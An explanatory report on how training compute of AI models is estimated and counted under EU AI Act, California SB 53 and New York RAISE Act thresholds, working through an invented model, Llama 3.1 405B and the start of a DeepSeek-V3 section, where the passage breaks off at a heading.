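# How far apart the lowest and highest defensible training-compute estimates of published AI models are

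## Compute thresholds and the choices the counting rules leave open

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Chips usually perform the two together in one fused step, which counts as two FLOP. For a language model, the total depends mainly on the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training) and the number of tokens (fragments of words) the model processes during training. For example, a common shortcut gives an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens.

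Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have tied legal duties to training compute. It is appealing because developers can work it out before training starts and because it loosely tracks what a model can do. However, developers have to estimate it, and the guidance on counting lets them choose the formula, the inputs and what counts as part of training. The invented model is 10% below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but other permitted choices put the same training run above it. The gap between the lowest and highest defensible estimates can therefore decide which duties apply.

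### What crossing a threshold triggers

| Threshold | Law | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | In addition: notification, model evaluation, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
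| 10²⁶ operations | California, SB 53 | Incident reports; heavier duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A transparency report; published safety protocols from developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |

The 10²³ figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the AI Act itself. Under this indicative criterion, the Commission regards a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is still not general-purpose, because its range of tasks is narrow, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can qualify.

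The Act itself sets the higher European threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a model above this threshold has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers of open-source models above the threshold lose their usual exemption from the documentation duties. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider.

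The Commission has been able to impose those fines since 2 August 2026, and providers of models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, has relied on technical talks with companies and expects to use formal powers where talks fail.

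The American threshold is ten times higher. The amended New York text, as published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York took this wording almost verbatim from California, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and in the same amendment dropped two other tests: a compute cost above $100 million and derivation from a frontier model by distillation.

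Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that all frontier developers in New York must provide a transparency report. Large developers must also publish safety protocols, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if death is imminent, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's earlier comparison, *NY Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

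The shared American definition contains no method of estimation, margin of error or list of exclusions. A developer whose true total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ therefore cannot use the definition to justify reporting 9.9 × 10²⁵. But the definition also does not mention the generation of synthetic training data, which the European rules explicitly count. A regulator could still argue for counting it, because the word "include" leaves the American list of what counts open.

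### Two formulas for one training run

Most of a language model's parameters are entries in large matrices. For each token, the chip multiplies each entry by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two FLOP per parameter. The forward pass, in which the model computes its prediction, therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters.

Training then works backwards from the error in that prediction. For every matrix the backward pass needs two products, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One product yields the error signal for the layer before; the other yields the correction for the matrix's own entries. Together they cost 4N. A full pass thus takes 6N FLOP per token, and for D training tokens

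C ≈ 6ND.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) derive the same factor of six in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They illustrate where the factor comes from with a parameter that the developer has frozen, which takes four operations instead of six because the chip doesn't compute a correction for it. They also specify that N means active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so the parameters that a token doesn't pass through add no operations for that token.

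The shortcut leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones in the text. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. In a standard transformer with *l* layers and a width of *d* (the length of the list of numbers that represents one token), N is about 12·*l*·*d*². Attention over a context of *n* tokens adds about 2·*l*·*n*·*d* FLOP per token to the forward pass, which the shortcut counts as 2N. Attention therefore raises the total by a fraction of about *n*/(12*d*), and including the backward pass doesn't change that fraction.

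Suppose the invented model has 80 layers and a width of 10,240, which gives the required 100 billion parameters. With a context of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 6.7%, and the detailed count comes to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model may only look back, so half of all token pairs are irrelevant, and this count assumes that the software skips them. If the software instead computes them and discards the results, attention adds 13.3% and the total rises to 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the European threshold. At a context of 131,072 tokens, attention would take more computation than all the parameters put together, which is why Erben and colleagues recommend finer formulas for training on very long texts.

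The other approach starts from the machines:

C = N·L·H·U.

Here N is the number of chips, not parameters. L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. If the developer of the invented model used 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, for 66 days at 40% utilisation, the formula gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Utilisation in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%, according to Erben and colleagues.

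Utilisation can be measured in two ways. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) divides the number of operations required by the model's forward and backward passes by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) has the same denominator, but its numerator is all the operations the chips executed, including repeated work.

The difference matters because developers often save memory by discarding activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. If they recompute everything, the chips run the forward pass twice, which brings the total to 2N + 2N + 4N = 8N FLOP per token, or 8ND for the whole run. An extra forward pass takes the same compute whatever its purpose. In one kind of preference training, a frozen reference model processes the same tokens as the model being trained,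 and Erben and colleagues count 8N FLOP per token there too.

With full recomputation, HFU is therefore a third higher than MFU, so an MFU of 40% corresponds to an HFU of 53%. For the same training run of the hypothetical model, the hardware formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with MFU and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with HFU. If a source reports "utilisation" without specifying which version it means, the compute estimate is uncertain by that third.

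H and U also have to be based on the same number format. Chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so a utilisation of 40% measured against the 16-bit peak is 20% measured against the 8-bit peak. Mixing the formats halves or doubles the compute estimate.

A hardware estimate that uses a published MFU is usually not independent of the architecture-based estimate, because the developer usually calculated the MFU by dividing an architecture-based count such as 6ND by the number of chips, the training time and the peak speed per chip. Multiplying the MFU by the same three quantities returns the original count. Where the two methods disagree for a published model, the likely cause is rounding, chip hours that include interruptions or abandoned work, a different peak speed, or a disclosure about another stage of training.

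### What the Commission's annex counts

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contains the European counting rules. The Commission's download page gives only one publication date for the guidelines, 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. These dates are more likely to be errors than signs of a revision, because the update describes the same 10²³ criterion and reports no new counting rule, but the update alone is not enough to confirm this. Its summary of the July 2026 amendments to the Act also includes no change to the compute thresholds.

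Paragraph 118 of the annex gives "training compute" two meanings. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. To test whether a model is in the systemic-risk class, the provider must use the broader cumulative amount. The 10²³ and 10²⁵ thresholds therefore apply to slightly different quantities, and a developer cannot simply reuse the total from the lower test in the upper one.

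The general rule in paragraph 119 is that the cumulative amount includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Act's own examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under European Commission guidance, a developer that trained on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible counts the forward passes that produced the data, including rejected samples. If it generated 100 samples and kept ten, it counts all 100. A developer that started from existing weights or merged several models also adds the compute that went into those weights. Providers should track the total over the model's whole lifecycle, so later fine-tuning by the same company can push a model over the threshold.

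Paragraph 122 lists what "need not be included":

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming, that is, tests that look for weaknesses;
- research and failed experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them;
- the training of parent models whose outputs a distilled model learns from;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models;
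- recomputation of activations.

These items are easy to underestimate. Suppose the invented model's 15 trillion training tokens include one trillion written by an earlier model of the same size, and that the developer kept one in ten of the tokens the earlier model generated. Generating all 10 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which raises the cumulative total from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵. If the developer also publishes the data set, the first exclusion, read literally, removes this addition and puts the model back under the threshold. The Commission says it included that exclusion because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data. This reason fits data found on the internet much better than data the developer generated itself, but the text does not distinguish between the two.

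The outside experts, Erben and colleagues, had instead recommended leaving out reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledged that the Act's recitals list generating such data as something to count. For a mixture-of-experts model assembled from separately trained models, they proposed counting only the largest of those models, whereas the Commission adds the compute of all the inherited weights.

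The annex lets providers choose any method whose result falls within a margin of error, including the hardware-based and architecture-based approaches (paragraphs 123 and 124). They count all operations equally, whether the chip works with 8-bit or 32-bit numbers (paragraph 125). In the hardware-based approach, they use C = N·L·H·U, averaging the peak speed over chip types and adding up periods in which the number of chips differed (paragraphs 126 to 128). In the architecture-based approach, they multiply the number of passes by the operations per pass, and for "some dense large language models" they may use 6PD, where P is the total number of parameters (paragraphs 131 and 132).

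The final text leaves open some choices that the draft had settled. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025) defined P as the parameters active in a forward pass and averaged peak speed over number formats as well as chip types. The final version restricts the shortcut to dense models, whose total and active parameters are the same, so mixture-of-experts models have none. Their developers can still arrive at active parameters by counting operations per pass, but they have to work that out themselves. The final version also drops the reference to number formats. Under the rule that all operations count equally, it is clear how to count an 8-bit multiplication, but not which peak speed to enter for a run that mixes 8-bit and 16-bit work. When the two can't be separated, Erben and colleagues recommend using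 the peak speed of the smallest format, which they accept may overstate the total.

The definition of "large" in the same paragraph uses the wrong quantity. A footnote applies the shortcut where the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, but the derivation above shows that the width *d* should be compared with that twelfth instead. For a context of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000, which a model with a billion parameters exceeds by a factor of 90,000. The condition as printed is therefore met even when attention takes a large share of the compute.

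The annex also does not specify which utilisation U means. MFU is the natural reading, since developers need not count recomputation. But they are not prohibited from counting it, so a cautious developer can include it and report 8ND without breaking any rule.

The leading American developers have proposed their own rules through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Like the Commission, the Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute counts all operations equally, accepts both methods, and excludes discarded branches of development. It is firmer on recomputation, which it says developers "should not" count, but looser on the hardware method, which it describes as chip-days multiplied by peak speed, without adjusting for utilisation. For the invented model that product is 2.3 × 10²⁵, two and a half times the shortcut's figure. The Forum suggests such rough methods for a first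 assessment. The product is useful as an upper bound, but it would be wrong as an estimate for every real training run.

The two sets of rules differ most on tolerance. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, and its examples include leaving out embeddings, bias terms and layer normalisation. These omissions can only lower the count, so a developer who uses the full allowance reports 95% of the complete figure. The Commission's draft had the same 5% tolerance, but its final text raised it to 30%.

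### The thirty per cent margin

Paragraph 123 requires that the estimate be, in the provider's best judgement, accurate within an overall error margin of 30% "of the reported estimate". Write R for the reported figure and C for the true one. The rule says

0.7·R ≤ C ≤ 1.3·R.

Solved for the report, this becomes

C/1.3 ≤ R ≤ C/0.7.

A developer may therefore report anything from 77% to 143% of the true training compute. For any model, the highest permissible report is 1.86 times the lowest (1.3/0.7).

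Because the margin is 30% "of the reported estimate", a developer can report a figure below the 10²⁵ threshold for a model with a true total of up to 1.3 × 10²⁵. For example, a true total of 1.29 × 10²⁵ allows a report of 9.92 × 10²⁴, or 9.9 × 10²⁴ at the two significant figures that notifications require. If the margin were 30% of the true value, reports could run from 70% to 130% of it. The ratio of 1.86 would stay the same, but the limit would rise to 1.43 × 10²⁵. Under the actual wording, a developer could also honestly report a figure above the threshold for a model with a true total just above 7 × 10²⁴. The margin alone can therefore determine which side of the threshold the reported figure falls on when the true total is between 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵. For the lower threshold, this range is 7 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²³.

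Read literally, the paragraph arguably allows a developer who knows the true total to pick the low end on purpose. The figure must be accurate within 30%, so 9.9 × 10²⁴ passes when the true total is 1.29 × 10²⁵. The Commission has also announced that it will base its enforcement on these guidelines, which gives a provider who follows their exact wording some grounds for relying on it.

The case against it looks stronger. The Commission explains the margin by the difficulty of obtaining precise estimates, for example before training has finished, but a developer with complete logs doesn't have that difficulty. Under the Act, the presumption depends on the computation used, not the figure reported. The guidelines are not binding, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and an administrative tolerance cannot raise a threshold set by the legislature.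 The provider must also monitor its actual use of compute and notify the Commission once it knows that the total has passed the threshold, and a company whose own files put the total at 1.29 × 10²⁵ knows that it has. On this reading, the margin allows for errors but does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10²⁵.

The rules still leave developers a lot of discretion, and few would need to alter a known number to stay below the notification threshold. Suppose a company runs both formulas, gets 9.8 × 10²⁴ from the architecture and 1.1 × 10²⁵ from the hardware, and adopts the lower figure. It can sincerely believe that this figure is accurate within 30%, and no rule in the annex directs it to use the higher one or an average. Erben and colleagues had proposed the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which here is 1.04 × 10²⁵ and would trigger the notification.

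The main safeguard is that providers are expected to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties. But a provider whose estimate is below 10²⁵ does not notify the AI Office, which sees the figure only if it asks for the documentation. Developers of open-source models can be exempt from drawing up the technical documentation that would include computational resources, as long as the model is not in the systemic-risk class. For these developers, an estimate below the threshold also preserves the exemption.

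### What an outsider can defend, and what a developer can

An outsider checking a published model works from disclosures such as parameters, tokens, chip hours and perhaps utilisation. The outside band is the range of figures these facts support, and its width reflects both missing information and free choices in counting. The developer has its own logs and can in principle know the total closely. The reporting band is the range of figures the developer could still report under the rules, and its width reflects the tolerance in those rules. A model can therefore have a narrow outside band and a wide reporting band, or the reverse if little about it is public.

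For the outside band the calculation takes the same steps for every model, as far as the disclosures allow:

1. 6ND, with active parameters and the disclosed number of training tokens. The invented model comes to 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. A detailed count, which adds attention at the context lengths that the developer used. Result: 9.6 × 10²⁴.
3. The hardware formula with the disclosed utilisation and the peak speed that belongs to it. Result: 9.0 × 10²⁴.
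4. The hardware formula with a utilisation of 50%, the value that the Commission uses in its own worked examples. Result: 1.13 × 10²⁵.
5. Additions of scope, such as fine-tuning, unpublished synthetic data or inherited weights, wherever a disclosure makes it possible to put a number on them.

The fourth step assumes 50% utilisation, a figure the Commission chose to illustrate the formula and nowhere calls a default. An outsider has good reason to use it when the developer has not disclosed utilisation, but the result stays within 30% of the reported figure only if the true utilisation is between 35% and 65%. Utilisation in practice ranges from 20% to 60%, and much of that range is below 35%, so assuming 50% will overstate the total more often than understate it. Where the developer has disclosed a lower utilisation, the figure from this step is hard to defend as a best estimate and mainly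 shows what the Commission's illustration would produce.

With nothing added to the scope, the outside band for the invented model runs from 9.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.13 × 10²⁵ operations, which includes the European threshold. The highest estimate is 1.25 times the lowest. A European band excludes recomputed operations because they add nothing to the model's capabilities and because both the Commission and the Forum allow developers to omit them. Excluding them is harder to justify for the American threshold, since its definition counts the operations used for training, which, read literally, includes repeated ones.

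The reporting band runs from C/1.3 to C/0.7, where C is the logged total. This overall margin already covers errors in method and input, so a developer cannot choose the lower of two methods and then subtract another 23%. Scope decisions about synthetic data or inherited weights change C itself, and the margin then applies to the new value. Outsiders do not have the logs, so they can only approximate the band by using the best public count as C. For the invented model, the detailed count of 9.6 × 10²⁴ gives a band from 7.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.37 × 10²⁵.

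## Llama 3.1 405B: a dense model with almost everything disclosed

Llama 3.1 405B is a language model that Meta released in July 2024 with downloadable weights. It is dense, so its total and active parameter counts are both 405 billion. Meta also published the number of training tokens, the type and number of chips, the chip hours and the utilisation. An outsider can therefore use both methods with little guesswork, and most of the remaining spread comes from the conventions.

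Most of the figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper by Meta's Llama Team. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens and puts the compute for pre-training, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict text, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and the 16-bit number format BF16. Meta's model card, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model, out of 39.3 million for the three sizes in the family. The survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the same figure for the 405B model.

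Meta reports utilisation for three configurations of the training run:

| Chips | Context length (tokens) | Achieved speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

Meta's stated total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ seems to be a round planning number that also fits the finished run, so it is weak evidence of how much computation the chips actually did. It looks like a rounded result of the 6ND shortcut, but Meta also used it as its planning budget. From experiments on small models, Meta calculated that the best use of this budget would be a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The shortcut gives 3.99 × 10²⁵ for that combination, 5% more than the budget. *Compute-intensive models*, a public database table maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, lists the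 total as "Stated in paper" and gives the shortcut as a check.

### Counting from the architecture

The shortcut takes one line:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

It leaves out attention, which can be calculated from the published architecture. In each layer, the model compares a token with the *n* tokens in its context and then forms a weighted sum over the same *n* tokens. For a model of width *d*, each of these steps takes 2·*n*·*d* FLOP, so the forward pass takes 4·*n*·*d* FLOP per layer. The backward pass takes twice as much, so attention adds 12·*l*·*n*·*d* FLOP per token in a model with *l* layers.

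Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and Meta trained it mostly at a context length of 8,192 tokens. At that length, attention takes 2.03 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, compared with 2.43 × 10¹² for the parameters. Over the whole run, attention adds 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings the total to 4.11 × 10²⁵.

This counts every pair of tokens in the context. Leaving out the unused half, in which a token would attend to a later one, gives 3.95 × 10²⁵. The model's 128 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values to save memory, but this doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

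A detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* suggests that Meta's software skipped the irrelevant pairs. For very long texts, Meta split each sequence into chunks and gave each group of chips one early chunk and one late one to balance the load. This pairing makes sense only if late chunks take more work than early ones, which happens when the software skips pairs that point forwards but not when it computes every pair.

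Meta also stopped tokens from attending to other documents packed into the same sequence. It reports that this makes the computation uneven across chips, so the software evidently skips at least some of these cross-document token pairs too. For training at 8,192 tokens, 3.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore closer to the work performed than 4.11 × 10²⁵, and probably still slightly high.

Counting all pairs is nevertheless a common convention. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, a set of scripts for measuring how fast the company's chips train this model, gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for each sequence of 8,192 tokens. Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 1.9 billion such sequences, which brings the total to 4.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The calculation assumes 16 sets of keys and values, but Meta's architecture has 8. Correcting this lowers the total by 1%, to 4.10 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly the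 all-pairs figure above.

In the last part of pre-training, Meta used about 800 billion tokens, roughly 5% of the total, to extend the model's context from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. At the full length, attention takes two thirds as much compute as the parameters, even counting only the half of the token pairs that causal attention needs. If the 800 billion tokens are part of the 15.6 trillion and Meta processed all of them at the full length, total training compute is 4.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

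Erben and colleagues calculate 4.06 × 10²⁵ in detail, also assuming that about 5% of the training used a context length of 131,000 tokens. The close match suggests that they too counted only half of the pairs and included the long texts in the 15.6 trillion tokens. They cite the small difference from the shortcut as a reason to use the shortcut in most cases. Their figure is probably a little high, because Meta lengthened the context in six stages and reached the full length only in the last. If the average length during those stages was half the maximum, the total is 4.01 × 10²⁵.

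A larger uncertainty is whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include the 800 billion from the long-context stage. In one passage, Meta describes training on 15.6 trillion tokens with a context of 8,192, "followed by" a stage that extends the context. Read literally, this means the 800 billion are additional, which raises the total to 4.27 × 10²⁵. Elsewhere, Meta gives 15.6 trillion as the total for pre-training and describes the long-context stage as part of pre-training.

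The learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each step changes the model, runs over 1.2 million steps. At the published batch sizes, that would cover about 17 trillion tokens, more than either reading allows. Meta may have stopped before the end, so the schedule doesn't show which reading is correct. Even for a model documented this well, an outsider can't determine the number of tokens to better than about 5%.

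### Counting from the chip hours

At the H100's BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the chips would perform 1.10 × 10²⁶ operations in 30.84 million GPU-hours. Multiplying by the disclosed MFU gives 4.17 × 10²⁵ at 38%, 4.50 × 10²⁵ at 41% and 4.72 × 10²⁵ at 43%. Using Meta's achieved speeds instead of the peak and MFU changes these results by about 1%, which is within the rounding of the published percentages.

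The middle figure is the most plausible. The 38% applies only to the long-context stage, and the 43% only to the time when Meta used 8,192 chips. The 30.84 million chip-hours would have taken 157 days with 8,192 chips throughout, compared with 78 days with 16,384. The 43% result is therefore an upper limit for the disclosed utilisation.

MFU and HFU hardly differ for this model, although the distinction can change other estimates by a third. Meta did not need to recompute activations when training on 8,192-token sequences, so the chips did not repeat the forward pass for about 95% of the tokens. If Meta recomputed everything in the long-context stage, the repeated work would add about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 3% of the total.

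At 41% utilization, the hardware estimate is 19% higher than the shortcut. A gap of this size is not unusual. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models in Epoch AI's database and report an average factor of 1.4 between them, with wide variation. For Llama 3.1 405B, the published details explain most of the gap.

Attention accounts for about two fifths of the gap, raising the architecture-based count from 3.79 to 4.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The remaining 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP corresponds to about 3 million chip hours, a tenth of the total. Time when the chips were reserved but not making progress can explain this remainder, as Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. An MFU measured while training is running doesn't apply to the rest of the time, so multiplying all the hours by 41% includes operations that waiting chips didn't perform.

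Failures caused some of the lost time. In one 54-day period, 466 interruptions stopped the job, or one every 2.8 hours. A single broken chip could force all the others to restart from the last saved state and repeat every step since. But Meta had shortened the restarts and automated most of them, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the failures lowered utilisation by only about 1%. Idle chips and maintenance, which interrupted training at least once a day, must account for some of the rest.

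The hours may also include work outside the final pre-training run. The model card defines them as "the total GPU time required for training each model", which could cover fine-tuning or abandoned stretches of training. Meta gives no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the hours went to useful work and how many were spent repeating lost steps or sitting idle.

Dividing the shortcut's 3.79 × 10²⁵ by 1.10 × 10²⁶ gives an average utilisation of 35% over the full 30.84 million hours, and the detailed count of 4.07 × 10²⁵ gives 37%. Meta's 38% to 43% applies only to the hours of productive training. The 35% and 37% are derived from the architecture-based count, so they can't independently check it.

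In *Estimation*, which describes the methods behind its database, Epoch AI prefers counting operations where possible because hardware estimates usually require an assumption about utilisation. Meta disclosed the utilisation for Llama 3.1 405B, but the hardware estimate is still less reliable because it also requires an assumption about the hours. Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend the hardware method for regulators because it is simple and an authority could check the estimate with the companies that supply the computing power, without seeing the architecture or the training data. Developers would then have to report utilisation averaged over the same hours they report, which Meta did not do.

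Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission's illustrative value, gives 5.49 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model can reach this level, since NVIDIA measured 54% to 55% on clusters of 576 to 2,304 H100s. But Meta used up to 16,384 chips and published lower utilisation figures for its own run, which take precedence over the assumed 50%.

### Fine-tuning and synthetic data

All the estimates so far cover only pre-training, while the European threshold applies to cumulative compute. Meta followed pre-training with six rounds of fine-tuning, in which the model learned to follow instructions from examples and from comparisons between better and worse answers. Meta does not report the compute for these rounds, but its paper gives enough information to calculate an upper bound for the main parts.

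In each round, Meta trained the largest model on example answers for 8,500 to 9,000 steps. If every step processed as many tokens as a pre-training step, about 16 million, six rounds of 9,000 steps would take 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 5.5% of the shortcut's total. The real figure is probably far lower, because fine-tuning batches are usually much smaller. Training on the comparisons adds more compute, but Meta chose a method that it found to need less than the alternatives it had tried.

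Meta also used its models to generate much of the fine-tuning data. For each prompt from its human annotators, it typically generated between 10 and 30 answers and kept the best. The European rules also count the compute used to generate the rejected answers, unless the data is publicly accessible. Answers in the final data set average 310 tokens, so generating 30 of them with a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per prompt, including reading the prompt. Meta would have needed almost 50 million prompts to add 1% to the pre-training compute, which is more than human annotators are likely to have written.

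Developers may leave research out of the compute total, so the runs Meta used to determine the best model size do not count. Including them would hardly matter, since the largest used 10²² FLOP, less than 0.03% of the final run's compute.

Scope matters little for this model because Meta trained it mainly on existing text and did not start from inherited weights. Even the generous allowance for fine-tuning changes the total by about as much as the choice of where to count the long-context tokens.

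### The band and the thresholds

| Method | Estimate (FLOP) | Average utilisation it implies over all chip hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 3.79 × 10²⁵ | 35% |
| With attention at 8,192 tokens, relevant pairs only | 3.95 × 10²⁵ | 36% |
| The same, with the long-context stage inside the 15.6 trillion tokens | 4.07 × 10²⁵ | 37% |
| With attention at 8,192 tokens, all pairs | 4.11 × 10²⁵ | 37% |
| Relevant pairs only, with the long-context stage on top | 4.27 × 10²⁵ | 39% |
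| Chip hours at 38% MFU | 4.17 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| Chip hours at 41% MFU | 4.50 × 10²⁵ | 41% |
| Chip hours at 43% MFU | 4.72 × 10²⁵ | 43% |
| Chip hours at an assumed 50% | 5.49 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| Chip hours at peak speed | 1.10 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

Defensible estimates of pre-training compute range from 3.79 × 10²⁵ to 4.72 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 1.25. The best-supported estimate is about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the detailed count agrees with the hardware estimate at that figure after a tenth of the chip time is excluded. Accepting the assumed utilisation of 50% would widen the range to a factor of 1.45.

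If we use the detailed count in place of Meta's own logs, the reporting band, which is the range of figures Meta could report under the rules, runs from 3.1 to 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It is wider than the outside band, the range an outsider could defend, because the European tolerance of 30% is larger than the disagreement between the methods for a model this well documented.

The choice of formula, attention count or utilisation does not affect the model's status in Europe, because even the lowest estimate is almost four times the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. To stay under that threshold with a model of this size, Meta would have had to stop training after about 4 trillion tokens. The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is more than twice the best-supported estimate, and only the estimate in the last row of the table is above that threshold.

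### Chip time at peak speed

The last row applies a sentence in the Frontier Model Forum's brief on measuring training compute that describes the hardware approach as multiplying "total chip-days used and the peak operations of that chip". Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours are 1.285 million chip-days, which at 989 trillion FLOP per second gives 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If this count were valid, Llama 3.1 405B would be a frontier model under the Californian and New York definitions.

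The literal reading has some merit. The sentence doesn't mention utilisation, and the brief calls both of its approaches valid. The method is also easy to check, since it requires only the chip type and the time used. It will catch every model whose actual compute is above the threshold, as long as the hours are complete and the peak speed matches the number format. A regulator that knew nothing about a developer's efficiency might reasonably start with it.

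The figure is not, however, a defensible estimate of training compute, because it measures the operations the chips could have performed rather than those used to train the model, which the American definition covers. Meta's chips would have had to average 91% of their peak speed to reach 10²⁶ operations in the recorded hours, but Meta reports at most 43%.

The method also gives a higher estimate when the software is less efficient. At the speed NVIDIA measured on 2,304 chips, training the same model on 15.6 trillion tokens at a context of 8,192 would take 21.4 million chip-hours. The peak-speed product would then be 7.6 × 10²⁵, well under the American threshold. NVIDIA's short benchmark leaves out long texts and weeks of hardware failures, so the comparison with Meta is not exact. But the same training steps could fall on either side of the threshold depending on how well the engineers had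 tuned the cluster, which should not affect a measure meant to track what a model can do.

The rest of the brief also counts against the literal reading. It says that the product "approximates" the total, and it prefers the architectural formula for precision. The peak-speed product is 2.7 times the detailed count, far outside the brief's 5% tolerance. It would also be odd to exclude recomputed operations, which the chips performed, but include operations that they never performed. Erben and colleagues added a utilisation rate to the formula when they built their proposed European guidance on the brief.

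Europe's 30% margin also rules out the figure. A developer may report 1.10 × 10²⁶ only if the true total is at least 7.7 × 10²⁵, and every count of Meta's run is far below that.

Because the product is an upper bound, it still works for screening. A developer whose result is below the threshold needs no finer estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, the product is slightly above a threshold of 10²⁶, so a developer in Meta's position would have to do the second calculation, which gives about 4 × 10²⁵.

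## DeepSeek-V3: a sparse model trained with 8-bit arithmetic

DeepSeek-V3 is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 with downloadable weights. Its documentation is almost as complete as that of Llama 3.1 405B, but two features make its training compute easier to miscount. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek ran most of the training arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. Counting all the parameters puts the total at six times the European threshold, and a mistake about the number format puts it less than 1% below the threshold. The best-supported total is about 40% of the threshold.

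DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the main inputs. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the American export rules of October 2022. The training took 2.788 million chip hours:

| Stage | H800 hours |
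|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the context to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 |

These hours leave out earlier research and experiments, which the European rules also allow developers to omit.

### Active and total parameters

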